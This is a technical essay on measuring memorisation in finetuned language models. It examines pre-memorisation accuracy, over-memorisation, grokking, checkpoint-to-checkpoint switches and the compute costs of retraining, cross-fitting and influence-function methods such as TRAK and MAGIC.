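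4. Calculate the problem's pre-memorisation accuracy in each of the other runs, with a copying threshold chosen on separate problems.
5. Compare the two across problems, using rank correlation, and check whether problems with a pre-memorisation accuracy of 0.7 really have an accuracy of about 0.7 in the runs that left them out.

The comparison should concentrate on problems that the finished model copies, because for all others pre-memorisation accuracy is the same as present accuracy. It should use pre-memorisation accuracy from single runs as well as the average over many, since a developer has only one run. To find the highest possible correlation, the researchers could, for each problem, split the runs that left it out into two halves and see how well the halves agree.

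Including a few problems with deliberately wrong answers would help to check the results. A model trained without the misprint in Natalia's problem would almost never answer 74, so a good proxy should give the misprint a value near 0. If pre-memorisation accuracy is high for many such problems, the model must be storing answers before it learns the wording of the traces.

The same runs would provide several measures that take less compute, including cumulative loss, accuracy after the first epoch and the pretrained model's accuracy before any finetuning. If the pretrained model's accuracy ranked the problems just as well, pre-memorisation accuracy would mostly be measuring how hard they are. Pre-memorisation accuracy would be worth computing if it did better than these measures on copied problems and agreed with the retraining results almost as closely as the two halves of the retrained models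 agree with each other. A rank correlation of about 0.8, which learning time achieves on CIFAR-100, would be useful for choosing a batch of problems to inspect, but many individual comparisons would still be wrong.

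## Does later training change the verdict?

Pre-memorisation accuracy describes a model before it starts to copy, but developers release the model as it is at the end of training. That may be several epochs later, and whoever downloads the model may finetune it again. A score that was right at epoch 3 could be out of date by epoch 10, and the formula allows the score to change only a little.

### A score that stops moving

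Suppose a model starts copying a target trace at epoch $c$ and copies it at every checkpoint after that. Masked accuracy is 0 from epoch $c$ onward, so the maximum in the formula keeps the value it had before copying, $M = \max_{m' < c} \mathrm{Acc}_{m'}$. For every later epoch $m$,

$$\mathrm{PreMemAcc}_m = \min\{M,\ \mathrm{Acc}_m\}.$$

If accuracy on the original problem stays near 1, the score stays at $M$. For Natalia's problem, $M$ was 0.7, so the score would be 0.7 after both four and forty epochs, even if the model's accuracy after an unfamiliar opening dropped from 70% to 20% in between. Only failure on the original problem could lower the score, and a model that has stored the solution rarely fails on that problem.

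Kang and colleagues found that the score predicts how well the model still solves training problems when given unfamiliar openings, but they tested this only after six epochs. Their result doesn't show whether the same scores would still predict this after ten or twenty.

A constant score may be correct, because the researchers calibrated the measure to predict test accuracy. If test accuracy levels off once copying starts, the score should too. But a constant score is a problem if other aspects of the model's behaviour keep changing.

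### Over-memorisation

Ruan and colleagues' overtrained model gave very low probabilities to the reference solutions to test problems but still solved most of the problems. They call this state "over-memorisation". It appears sooner at high learning rates, but it eventually appears at low ones too. It also appeared sooner when they updated all the model's weights than when they used LoRA, which needs fewer computing resources because it trains only a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed.

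The pattern also appears outside mathematics. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, perplexity rose from 1.8 to 4.1 between epochs 2 and 10 while accuracy went from 47% to 51%. Ruan and colleagues also report stable accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. But accuracy on GPQA after finetuning was between 22% and 25%, about what guessing among four options would give, so there was little skill to lose.

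Their main evidence about robustness is the comparison of epochs 3 and 10 given earlier, which used a single LoRA run. Here are the GSM8K results for each of the four added openings:

| Prompt | Epoch 3 | Epoch 10 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.6% | 76.4% | +0.8 |
| "First, let's tackle this…" | 76.7% | 74.7% | −2.0 |
| "Today, we'll work through…" | 72.0% | 70.3% | −1.7 |
| "We understand the problem…" | 73.9% | 72.0% | −1.9 |
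| "That's a great question!…" | 73.6% | 72.5% | −1.1 |
| Average of the four openings | 74.1% | 72.4% | −1.7 |

The released GSM8K test set has 1,319 problems, so a single accuracy near 75% has a standard error of about 1.2 points. Both checkpoints answered the same problems, so the standard error of the difference between their accuracies depends on how often exactly one of them is right. If that happens on a share $d$ of the problems, the standard error is about $\sqrt{d/1319}$. Ruan and colleagues don't report $d$, but if it were 0.2, this error would also be about 1.2 points.

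On that assumption, the gain of 0.8 on the original prompt is well within chance, and so is each of the four losses on its own. All four are losses, but they aren't independent, because they involve the same problems and the same two checkpoints. The standard error of their average would be between 0.6 and 1.2 points, so the average loss of 1.7 points is between 1.4 and 2.7 standard errors from zero, which is suggestive at best. These standard errors also leave out the variation between training runs.

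The drop on problems from other sources, from 60.2% to 58.1%, has a different weakness as evidence. Almost half of it comes from MMLU-STEM, a multiple-choice test on which accuracy fell from 17.9% to 12.0%. Both scores are well below the 25% expected from guessing among its four options, which suggests that the models often failed to answer in the expected format. The drop may therefore have more to do with format than with reasoning. Without MMLU-STEM, the average drop is 1.2 points.

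The evidence that the later checkpoint had become narrower is much stronger. Ruan and colleagues compared normal and over-memorised versions of three models, each finetuned in two ways. In all six comparisons, the over-memorised model's answers were 28% to 51% less varied in meaning. This hardly matters with one attempt per problem, but the normal Llama model did better whenever the researchers sampled three or more answers and counted a problem as solved if any was correct. It was also easier to tell which examples the over-memorised Llama model had been trained on. A simple test based on loss ranked a random training example above a random unseen one 72% of the time, up from 58.5% for the normal model. With 500 examples of each kind, that is far more than chance would produce.

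If a model copied most of its training traces by epoch 3, its pre-memorisation accuracy would hardly register any of this narrowing.

### Stopping earlier, averaging and reweighting

Ruan and colleagues recommend training for one to four epochs, or choosing the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy among those with acceptably low validation perplexity. The case for early checkpoints isn't uniform. With LoRA, accuracy on other sources was 71.3% after epoch 1 and 67.9% after epoch 9. With PiSSA, a variant of LoRA, it was 68.0% after epoch 1 but 65.5% after both epoch 2 and epoch 10, so on this measure epoch 10 was no worse than epoch 2. (These averages seem to leave out MMLU-STEM, which would explain why they are higher than those above.)

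They also tried averaging the weights of the two checkpoints. If $\Delta_3$ and $\Delta_{10}$ are the changes that finetuning had made to the pretrained weights $\theta_{\text{base}}$ by epochs 3 and 10, the merged model is

$$\theta_{\text{merge}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \tfrac{1}{2}(\Delta_3 + \Delta_{10}).$$

It scored 78.5% on GSM8K and 61.4% on other sources, better than either checkpoint on both.

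Another remedy multiplies each token's loss by $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives the token, so a token at 0.95 counts for a twentieth of its usual weight. After ten epochs, a model trained this way matched the ordinary one on GSM8K and scored 60.9% on other sources, compared with 58.1% for the ordinary model. More than half of that gain came from MMLU-STEM, where the model trained with the new loss still did worse than guessing.

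Pre-memorisation accuracy cannot distinguish a merged model from the epoch 10 model if both still answer the training problems correctly, even if one is more robust. The merged model was never a checkpoint in the run, but it shares the epoch 10 model's training history from before copying began, so the formula gives both the same scores.

### Finetuning the model again on something else

Over-memorisation might do little visible harm until someone trains the model further. Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*, tested this with Qwen3.5-9B-Base, which could already solve about 95% of the test problems. He used LoRA to train copies on correct solutions the model had written, with the same number of updates for each copy. One copy was trained on 579 solutions, about eight times each. Another was trained on 4,480 solutions, once each. A third was trained on the same 579 problems as the first,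 equally often, but with a different correct solution almost every time.

Sheikh then trained each copy on everyday instructions that had nothing to do with mathematics, either for one epoch or in a harsher test of 20 updates at three times the learning rate. The table shows accuracy on 221 unseen competition problems:

| Solutions seen in training | Before the instructions | After one epoch | After the harsher test |
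|---|---|---|---|
| 579, about eight times each | 95.4% | 86.0% | 59.3% |
| The same run, stopped after about three passes | 95.1% | not run | 94.0% |
| 4,480, once each | 94.6% | 94.8% | 94.7% |
| 579 problems, new solutions | 94.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% |

The first two rows come from the same training run. Between three and eight passes, accuracy on unseen problems barely changed, but the model could no longer withstand the harsher test. The copy with new solutions still could, so the cause seems to be repetition of the same texts, not the small number of problems.

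Sheikh looked for a warning sign in the probability each copy assigned to the original model's own solutions. Training on repeated text had made those solutions about 10% less likely per token, which set that copy apart from the other two. But another copy, trained without repetition on less varied solutions, moved three-quarters as far from the original model and stayed robust. The sign can flag a model trained on repeated text, but it doesn't explain the damage or predict its size.

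Pre-memorisation accuracy would probably have given no warning either. The repeated solutions still had a perplexity of about 1.32, above the illustrative threshold of 1.2, so the model wouldn't count as copying them and its score would equal its current accuracy. Recalculating the score after the instruction training might show a fall, but only if accuracy on the training problems had fallen too, and Sheikh reports accuracy only on unseen problems.

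After five updates on solutions to new problems, the model trained on repeated solutions had closed 98% of the accuracy gap that the harsher test had opened between it and the model that saw each solution once. So the verdict that it could solve such problems was still true in one sense, although it had stopped solving them before those updates.

The size of the effect is uncertain, since the extra loss in the harsher test ranged from 12.6 to 61.1 points across other sets of repeated problems. Sheikh tested only LoRA. Mixing a few of the original solutions into a gentler version of the instruction training prevented the damage.

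### Evidence that longer training helps

*Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* found that models kept improving on test problems as they memorised their training solutions. After 16 epochs, the Olmo3-7B models had memorised these solutions almost perfectly, whether there were 200 or 3,200. They improved even though the loss on held-out solutions rose substantially, much as in Ruan and colleagues' experiments. For the same number of updates, repeating a small dataset also made models forget less of what they already knew than one pass over a larger dataset did.

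*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* reports that accuracy on problems from other fields first fell during finetuning, then recovered and kept improving. A researcher who stopped during the dip would have concluded that finetuning harms generalisation. While accuracy improved, the models' safety behaviour got worse.

Both experiments used long worked solutions with extended reasoning, and a model may learn more from each repetition of these than from the short solutions in MetaMathQA. Ability on unfamiliar problems can rise or fall after a model has memorised its training data. Pre-memorisation accuracy can't fall when this ability falls, and it can't rise with it on problems the model has copied.

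### More memorisation with the same amount of training

An epoch 10 model has both memorised more and trained longer than an epoch 3 model, so comparing the two can't separate these causes. *Memory Dial* holds the length of training fixed and changes the loss instead:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{std}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{mem}}.$$

The first term is the ordinary loss. The second is the same loss after dividing the model's raw scores by 0.1, which makes the differences between tokens' scores ten times larger. Raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 is meant to increase the pressure to memorise. The researchers trained six language models this way, repeatedly showing each one 50 questions from each of five benchmarks. They kept another 950 questions per benchmark out of training.

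Accuracy on the 50 seen questions rose with $\alpha$ in all 30 combinations of model and benchmark. Accuracy on unseen questions never differed by more than 0.7 points between $\alpha = 0$ and $\alpha = 1$, which is well within sampling error for 950 questions. A model can apparently memorise more without getting worse at new questions from the same source, which agrees with the steady test accuracy Ruan and colleagues found.

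The robustness test was inconclusive, as the researchers say. It compared accuracy on original and perturbed inputs from SWAG, a task in which a model picks the most likely of four continuations. Accuracy was between 28% and 31% at every setting. Guessing would give 25%, so accuracy had little room to fall when the inputs changed.

It's also unclear how well $\alpha$ isolates memorisation. According to the paper, the second term reinforces predictions the model is already confident about, but the formula implies otherwise when the confident prediction is correct. Suppose the model is choosing between two tokens and the right one leads by 0.5 in raw score. The ordinary loss pushes its score up with a strength of 0.38, and the sharpened loss with a strength of 0.07. If the right token trails by 0.5, the strengths are 0.62 and 9.9. So the sharpened loss mostly corrects wrong rankings and has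 little effect once the right token is ahead.

In the paper, the perplexity gap between unseen and seen text shrinks from 5.7 to 0.6 as $\alpha$ rises, and the researchers interpret this as stronger memorisation. But memorisation should widen the gap, because it makes the seen text more predictable. The paper also gives GPT-2 Small's accuracy on unseen ARC questions at $\alpha = 0$ as 46% in one table and 63% in another. Accuracy on unseen questions may well be stable, but I wouldn't rely much on this experiment as evidence about robustness.

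### Grokking: generalisation after memorisation

In grokking, a network generalises only long after it has memorised its training data. *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* (2025) puts the typical delay at tens or hundreds of thousands of training steps. Researchers first observed grokking in a two-layer transformer trained on a small algorithmic dataset.

Pre-memorisation accuracy would then be too low, possibly by a lot. Suppose a model copies the solution to the compound interest problem from epoch 3, when its best accuracy before that was 0.1, and learns how compound interest works at epoch 200. It might then solve 90% of new problems of that kind, but its pre-memorisation accuracy on the original would still be 0.1. Giving the finished model the same problem with a different interest rate could reveal the new ability. Retraining for 200 epochs without the problem could also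 reveal it, if the remaining data are enough to teach the method.

Generalisation can also disappear. *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (2025) describes networks that grokked, then stopped generalising after about ten million steps on the same data without weight decay. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) reports such a collapse in two small models and finds that weight decay reduced the drop in one of them. If a network still fits its training data during the collapse, its training accuracy stays the same through this change too.

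Finetuning a language model for a few epochs is very different from training for ten million steps on a toy dataset, so grokking matters here mainly if something like it happens in large models after far less repetition.

### Routing in OLMoE

*Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* looks for grokking in OLMoE, an open model with seven billion parameters. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many small networks (experts) and a router chooses a few of them for each token. The researchers took ten evenly spaced pretraining checkpoints and followed 10,000 training texts in each of four areas (mathematics, code, common sense and a scientific field). They counted a text as memorised from the first checkpoint at which its loss was low and stayed close to its final value.

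Different texts reached this point at different times. Benchmark accuracy in each area began to rise steadily only after the model had memorised many texts, and mathematics and code needed more memorised texts than the other areas. The researchers call this "local" grokking because each group of data has its own delay.

"Memorised" has an unusual meaning here, because it can describe something closer to generalisation than to copying. Pretraining went through the data roughly once, so a text could have a low, stable loss before the model trained on it, just because similar texts had made it predictable.

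The sharpest jumps in the paper are also partly due to how the researchers grouped the benchmark questions. Each group contains questions that the model began to answer consistently at the same step, so accuracy on the group must jump at that step. The delays between the paired training and test groups could still be real, but the sudden jumps aren't evidence for them.

Since the loss had stopped moving, the researchers looked for something that hadn't. They recorded which experts handled each memorised text, layer by layer, and tracked two quantities:

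- Pathway distance is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text's sequence of experts into another's. It fell after memorisation, so the model was handling different texts in increasingly similar ways.
- Pathway consistency measures how similar the chosen experts are from one layer to the next for a single text. It rose. (The printed formula has the opposite sign, with higher values meaning less consistency.)

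Across checkpoints, distance correlated with benchmark accuracy at −0.93 to −0.98, and consistency at 0.92 to 0.99. The correlation for training loss ranged from −0.07 to 0.79.

These correlations are based on very few checkpoints. The researchers used only checkpoints from after accuracy had started to rise, and the published rank correlations are exactly what four to six checkpoints with one tie would give. With so few checkpoints, any two quantities that change steadily will correlate strongly, even if they are unrelated.

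Still, routing has an advantage over pre-memorisation accuracy because it can keep changing after the loss has settled. A developer finetuning a mixture-of-experts model could record routing at every checkpoint without a held-out set. The study covers only pretraining, so we don't yet know whether routing would reveal a loss of robustness after copying.

### Abrupt switches between checkpoints

The experiments so far showed fairly gradual change, but Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) found sudden reversals in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*. They gave pretraining checkpoints a list of arithmetic problems whose answers were 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by a problem that broke the sequence, such as 68 − 60. A model that follows the pattern gives the next number in the sequence, and one that does the subtraction gives 8.

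OLMo3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, got 81% of these right after 2.17 trillion tokens of pretraining, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Wen and colleagues call this "mode-hopping" and found it in several other tests, including one in which the examples in the prompt label positive film reviews as negative and the model has to do the same.

They considered several ordinary explanations:

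- *General noise.* Accuracy on ten common datasets was steady over the same period of pretraining.
- *An all-or-nothing metric.* The difference in probability between the right answer and the tempting one also jumped.
- *Jitter from the optimiser.* One more training step changed the probabilities very little, even at a learning rate of 0.01. Averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings but didn't remove them.
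- *Too little training.* The models had trained on 9 to 90 times as much data as a standard rule for efficient training recommends.

The third test rules out changes from one step to the next, but changes could still build up over the many steps between the example's checkpoints, which are 20 billion tokens apart. Wen and colleagues suggest that general and shallow ways of answering compete for limited capacity in the model, and that recent training data determine which prevails. In a small experiment, they continued pretraining on data chosen to favour one or the other, and the model settled on the one the data favoured.

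The switches don't happen on all tests at once. With flipped labels, the correlation across checkpoints between two datasets of film reviews was only 0.43, so a checkpoint that reasons well on one test may follow the shallow pattern on another.

Internal measurements didn't predict the switches well either. In the first version of the study, published in May 2026, Wen and colleagues tried five measures based on activations and gradients, choosing the best layer for each. Their average correlations with generalisation were 0.45 to 0.54, but choosing the best layer of a random measure gave 0.4. This is another reason to want more checkpoints before trusting the routing measures.

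It is unclear how much of this applies to finetuning. Wen and colleagues finetuned models from different pretraining checkpoints and compared the results. After the same mathematical finetuning, a model that started from the checkpoint at 4.5 trillion tokens scored 36.3% on GPQA, and one that started from 4.9 trillion scored 29.8%. The starting point seems to affect how far finetuning generalises. But the comparison doesn't show whether a model switches back and forth within a single finetuning run, where it sees the same few thousand problems repeatedly instead of a stream of new text.

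If that does happen, the maximum in the pre-memorisation formula can make the score too high. Suppose a model solves Natalia's problem 80% of the time at epoch 1, slips into a shallow habit at epoch 2 and gets it right 10% of the time, then copies the trace from epoch 3. Its score is 0.8, the accuracy at epoch 1, and the minimum doesn't lower it because the model recalls the original perfectly. Saving checkpoints throughout a finetuning run, including after copying begins, and testing each one on the same altered problems would show whether such switches occur. Until someone does this, a developer who cares about robustness should test the checkpoint that users will get.

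## Do the cheap measures save enough to replace retraining?

The main argument for single-run measures is that retraining takes too much compute. Kang and colleagues call leave-one-out scores "computationally expensive", but they don't report how much compute their own measure, pre-memorisation accuracy, needs. By a rough count, it needs about a fiftieth of the compute of 100 retrainings, but about a third of the compute of a simpler form of retraining that tests every problem once. For several questions, testing the finished model takes less compute than either pre-memorisation accuracy or retraining.

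### The cost of each method

Let $N$ be the number of parameters in the model and $D$ the total number of tokens in the target traces. A common approximation is that a model needs about $2N$ arithmetic operations to process one token and $6N$ to train on it, because calculating the gradients takes twice as much work as making the prediction. One epoch therefore takes about $6ND$ operations. Sampling one solution to every training problem takes about $2ND$, if the sampled solutions are about as long as the target traces. Both estimates ignore the prompts.

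A six-epoch finetuning run takes $36ND$ FLOPs. Calculating pre-memorisation accuracy from four samples per problem at six checkpoints takes another $4 \times 6 \times 2ND = 48ND$, more than the run itself. The perplexities can come from the losses that training already calculates, or from an extra pass at each checkpoint, which adds $12ND$ in total. Retraining 100 times on random 70% subsets takes $100 \times 0.7 \times 36ND = 2{,}520ND$. Five-fold cross-fitting, which trains five models that each leave out a different fifth of the problems, takes $152ND$.

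Suppose the model has eight billion parameters, the 7,500 target traces average 100 tokens, and one processor sustains $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second. The original run then takes nine minutes.

| Method | Extra work | Compute | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative loss | Record losses during training | almost none | almost none |
| Altered prompts or problems | Four solutions to one altered version of each training problem | $8ND$ | 2 minutes |
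| Pre-memorisation accuracy | Four solutions to each problem at six checkpoints | $48ND$ | 12 minutes |
| Five-fold cross-fitting | Five runs, then four solutions to each problem | $152ND$ | 38 minutes |
| Random subsets | 100 runs | $2{,}520ND$ | 10.5 hours |

Sampling usually takes longer than its operation count suggests, because the model generates one token at a time. This reduces the advantage of pre-memorisation accuracy over cross-fitting, which consists mostly of training. But a developer can skip some of the sampling, because masked accuracy is 0 wherever the model copies the trace. Only samples from before copying and from the last checkpoint are needed. If the model copies nearly everything from epoch 3 onward, sampling at epochs 1, 2 and 6 is enough, which reduces the operation count from $48ND$ to $24ND$.

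For a dataset as small as GSM8K, even 100 retrainings would take one processor less than half a day, so computing time alone doesn't explain why leave-one-out scores for finetuned reasoning models are so hard to find. But with reasoning traces of 10,000 tokens each, all the times in the table grow at least a hundredfold, to about 1,050 hours for the random subsets and 63 hours for cross-fitting.

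### Five-fold cross-fitting

Cross-fitting gets one held-out result for every training problem:

1. Split the training problems into five equal folds, keeping close variants of a problem in the same fold.
2. Train five models for six epochs, each on four of the folds.
3. Sample four solutions to each problem from the one model that didn't train on it.

Training takes $5 \times 0.8 \times 36ND = 144ND$ of compute, and sampling adds $8ND$. With $K$ folds, training takes $36(K-1)ND$. Two folds would therefore take $44ND$ including sampling, slightly less than pre-memorisation accuracy needs, but each model would see only half the data.

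If the finished model always answers a problem correctly, one minus the problem's held-out accuracy in cross-fitting estimates its leave-one-out memorisation score. Cross-fitting doesn't require a copying threshold or a target trace, so it also works for problems that come with only a final answer. Its estimates will tend to be slightly high, because the cross-fitted models train on a fifth less data than the finished one.

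With one run per fold, the results for individual problems are very noisy. Suppose models trained without Natalia's problem solve it half the time on average. If each model gets it right in half of its samples, four samples give a standard error of 0.25. If instead half the models always solve it and the other half never do, the result will be 0 or 1, depending on which kind of model the developer trained. The standard error is then 0.5, and taking more samples from the same model doesn't reduce it.

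With a large compute budget, training on random subsets is better than repeating five-fold cross-fitting. If 100 runs each use 70% of the data, about 30 models will have missed any given problem, so the standard error of its held-out accuracy is at most about 0.09. Getting one held-out result for every problem takes an average of $84ND$ of compute this way, compared with $144ND$ for cross-fitting. Cross-fitting is a reasonable first check when one noisy result per problem is enough.

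Pre-memorisation accuracy also suffers from noise, because it is the highest of several estimates. If a model solves a problem half the time at each of three checkpoints before it starts copying, and each checkpoint's accuracy is estimated from four samples, the highest of the three estimates averages about 0.71. Calibrating the threshold can offset this inflation on average, but not for each problem, because problems differ in how many checkpoints come before the model starts copying.

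### Held-out sets and progressive validation

Cross-fitting also estimates average accuracy on new problems. Blum, Kalai and Langford compared this estimate with one from an ordinary held-out set in their 1999 paper *Beating the Hold-Out*. A five-fold estimate averages five estimates, each with the same error distribution as an estimate from a single held-out set containing a fifth of the data. Averaging can't increase the expected size of the error. They also proved that, under mild conditions, it strictly reduces the variance when there are more than two folds but fewer folds than examples.

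Leaving out one example at a time can fail to improve the accuracy estimate. One of their examples is a learner that predicts "positive" if it has seen an even number of positive examples and "negative" otherwise. If the full dataset contains an even number of positives, leaving out a positive example makes the count odd, so the learner wrongly predicts "negative". Leaving out a negative example keeps the count even, so the learner wrongly predicts "positive". The estimated accuracy is 0%, although the learner would be right half the time on new data that is half positive.

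The worst-case guarantee for cross-fitting is also no stronger than for one fold. With 7,500 problems in five folds, the true accuracy is at most 3.2 points below the estimate, with 95% confidence. If all 7,500 results were independent, the margin would be 1.4 points. The guarantee covers a combined model that picks one of the five models at random for each new problem, but a developer would normally release a sixth model trained on all the problems. Earlier guarantees for that sixth model required a form of stability, meaning that the extra data couldn't change the result too much.

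In the same paper, Blum and colleagues introduced progressive validation, which tests a model on one held-out example, adds that example to the training data, retrains, and moves on to the next. The estimate is in many ways as good as one from an ordinary held-out set of the same size, but the models also train on half of the held-out examples on average.

The first epoch of finetuning does something similar without any retraining. The model predicts each batch before it updates on that batch, so the first-epoch losses come from weights that have not yet trained on those problems. Sampling four solutions to each problem before the model trains on it would take $8ND$ of compute and give an accuracy unaffected by the problem's own trace. A developer could pause training ten times during the epoch, each time sampling solutions to the next tenth of the problems.

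The model has barely started finetuning when it sees problems early in the epoch, but it has trained on nearly the whole dataset by the time it sees those at the end, so a low accuracy on Natalia's problem might only mean that it came first. Averaging over several runs with different data orders would reduce this effect, and a developer who is trying out learning rates may already have such runs. The results would still describe a model in its first epoch, which may be much weaker than the finished one.

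### What a calibrated threshold saves

Pre-memorisation accuracy saves nothing when measuring average accuracy, because the held-out set used for calibration already gives that directly. Generating four solutions to each of the 1,319 problems in the GSM8K test set takes about $1.4ND$ of compute. One possible exception is a developer with very little data, who could calibrate the threshold on early runs, then add the held-out problems to the training data for the final run and use pre-memorisation accuracy to estimate how well that model generalises.

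Any larger saving has to come from judging individual problems, and it grows with each later run that reuses the threshold. For ten such runs, pre-memorisation accuracy would take $480ND$ of compute and cross-fitting $1{,}520ND$, but the saving is useful only if the accuracy values for individual problems agree with the results of retraining.

If the developer wants to know which training problems the model gets wrong after an unfamiliar opening, testing this directly takes less compute than predicting it. Sampling four solutions to every problem with one added opening takes $8ND$ of compute, a sixth of what pre-memorisation accuracy requires. Kang and colleagues point out that someone has to write openings to suit the task, whereas their measure needs no knowledge of the subject. But writing an opening such as "We know that" requires very little knowledge of mathematics.

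### Influence functions

Another way to save compute is to predict the result of retraining mathematically. Give each training example $i$ a weight $w_i$ that multiplies its loss. Ordinary training sets every weight to 1, and setting $w_i = 0$ removes the example. Let $f(w)$ be the loss on some problem of interest, called the query, after training with those weights. The influence of example $i$ is the derivative of $f$ with respect to $w_i$, and it gives the estimate

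$$f(\text{without } i) - f(\text{with } i) \approx -\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}.$$

To estimate whether a model memorised Natalia's problem, the query would be that same problem.

The classical method assumes that training has reached the minimum of a convex loss. Let $H$ be the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss with respect to the model's parameters. Removing example $i$ then changes the query's loss by approximately

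$$\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla \ell_q^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla \ell_i.$$

The gradient $\nabla \ell_i$ measures how strongly example $i$ pulls on the parameters. Multiplying it by $H^{-1}$ converts that pull into a change in the parameters, which is larger in directions where the loss surface is flat. The gradient $\nabla \ell_q$ then converts the parameter change into a change in the query's loss.

For an eight-billion-parameter model, $H$ would have $6.4 \times 10^{19}$ entries, so researchers have to approximate it. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) approximated it for models with up to 52 billion parameters, and its estimates were competitive with those of iterative methods that need much more computation. This shows that the calculation is possible for large models, but it doesn't show that the estimates match the results of retraining.

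Influence estimates are often too inaccurate in deep networks to replace retraining. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) found fairly accurate estimates in small, shallow networks but often erroneous ones in deep and wide networks such as ResNet-50. Their quality also depended on weight decay and on which test points the researchers chose. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023), Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues considered the reason for this fragility still unclear and examined how the estimates are validated. Retraining results for one example are noisy, so they could account for some of the disagreement with the estimates.

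Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the error in influence estimates into five parts and concluded that practical estimates are often a good match for something other than retraining. Roughly, they predict how the finished model would change if it were pushed to do worse on an example while its parameters and other predictions stayed close to their current values. This can still help to find mislabelled examples. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion by looking at the training path, finding that the predictions hold for a limited amount of further finetuning, then become less accurate as the original and altered runs diverge.

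Results on language models are mostly discouraging too. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) reports poor performance in most of its tests. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) tested three approximations by retraining GPT-2-type models on controlled splits of the data. On average, high-influence examples were relevant to the model's output, but they didn't always contain the grammatical pattern or fact in question. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) needed 270 retrained models to validate its influence scores for a language model with 67 million parameters, and cautions that the scores may not predict how much effect retraining would have.

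### TRAK and MAGIC

*TRAK* (2023) introduced an approximation that needs less compute because it treats the model as linear in its parameters near the end of training. It calculates a gradient for every example, compresses each gradient with a random projection, and applies an influence formula to the results. Averaging over several checkpoints or models improves the estimates. If the queries are the training problems themselves, each checkpoint takes about $6ND$ of compute plus the projections, so ten saved checkpoints would take a little over $60ND$. Training separate models to average over would take far more.

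To test such methods, researchers often use the linear datamodeling score. They retrain the model many times, leaving out a different random subset of the training data each time, and calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses on a query. A score of 1 means the method ranks the subsets perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than guessing.

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) reports that TRAK and EK-FAC, a widely used approximation of $H$, did badly in its tests. With 1% of the data removed, existing methods scored about 0.25 on small image classifiers and no better than guessing on Gemma-2B, a two-billion-parameter language model finetuned with LoRA. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) reports that its own method scored at most 0.11 on a finetuned model with 14 million parameters, after a wide search for good settings.

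MAGIC, the method that Ilyas and Engstrom propose, scored 0.96 on the image classifiers and 0.97 on Gemma-2B. Instead of approximating the derivative, it calculates it exactly by working backwards through the training run:

1. Start from the finished model and calculate how the query's loss depends on its parameters.
2. Reload the previous training state and the batch used at that step.
3. Calculate how much each example in the batch affected the query's loss through that update.
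4. Work out how the query's loss depends on the earlier state, then repeat from step 2 until reaching the start of training.
5. Add up each example's effects over all the steps.

MAGIC also fixes the starting weights, data order and every other source of randomness, so it predicts what one particular run would have done with different data, whereas Feldman's score averages over runs. MAGIC's prediction is arguably more relevant to a developer who has only one model.

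The calculation requires training to be smooth, meaning that small changes in the weights on the data cause only small changes in the derivative. Many standard training procedures aren't smooth, but Ilyas and Engstrom found that starting from a model with a few hundred steps of pretraining was enough to make training smooth. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that MAGIC works well for small finetuned language models. MAGIC scored 0.995 on a 92-million-parameter model finetuned on children's stories.

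Training from scratch is harder for MAGIC. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) applied it to a small language model learning arithmetic over 30,518 steps. The derivative grew by 0.4% to 0.5% with each step backwards through training, which compounds to a factor of at least $10^{52}$, and 44.7% of the scores overflowed. Limiting the derivative's size removed the overflow, but MAGIC then scored only about 0.2. Over windows of 100 steps in a slightly larger model, it scored 0.86 to 0.99.

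A GSM8K run like those of Kang and colleagues has only about 350 updates, so its length doesn't necessarily rule out MAGIC, but the learning rate might still be a problem. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested approximations that also follow the training path, using a finetuned Llama 3.2-1B. They compared each method's predictions with the measured effect of removing an example from one update. The best method had a rank correlation of 0.67 at a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$ but only 0.28 at $6 \times 10^{-6}$. Kang and colleagues used an even higher rate, $2 \times 10^{-5}$, for their tests of unfamiliar openings.

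### Why MAGIC doesn't make memorisation scores cheap

Each MAGIC query takes three to five times as much compute as training, or $108ND$ to $180ND$ for a six-epoch run. One query gives the influence of all 7,500 training problems on Natalia's problem, but the memorisation score uses only the influence of Natalia's problem on itself. Retraining once without that problem, with the same starting weights and data order, gives the actual result and takes $36ND$. Scoring every problem with MAGIC would require 7,500 queries, which would take three to five times as much compute as retraining 7,500 times. MAGIC is much better suited to finding which training problems affect a given answer.

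Chen and colleagues try to reduce the computation needed for many queries. Because differentiation is linear, one backward calculation can measure a weighted combination of queries, and they choose the combinations to preserve as much information as possible. With 100 combinations for 500 queries, their method scored about 0.55, compared with 0.995 for 500 separate calculations. Each combination requires an additional forward calculation.

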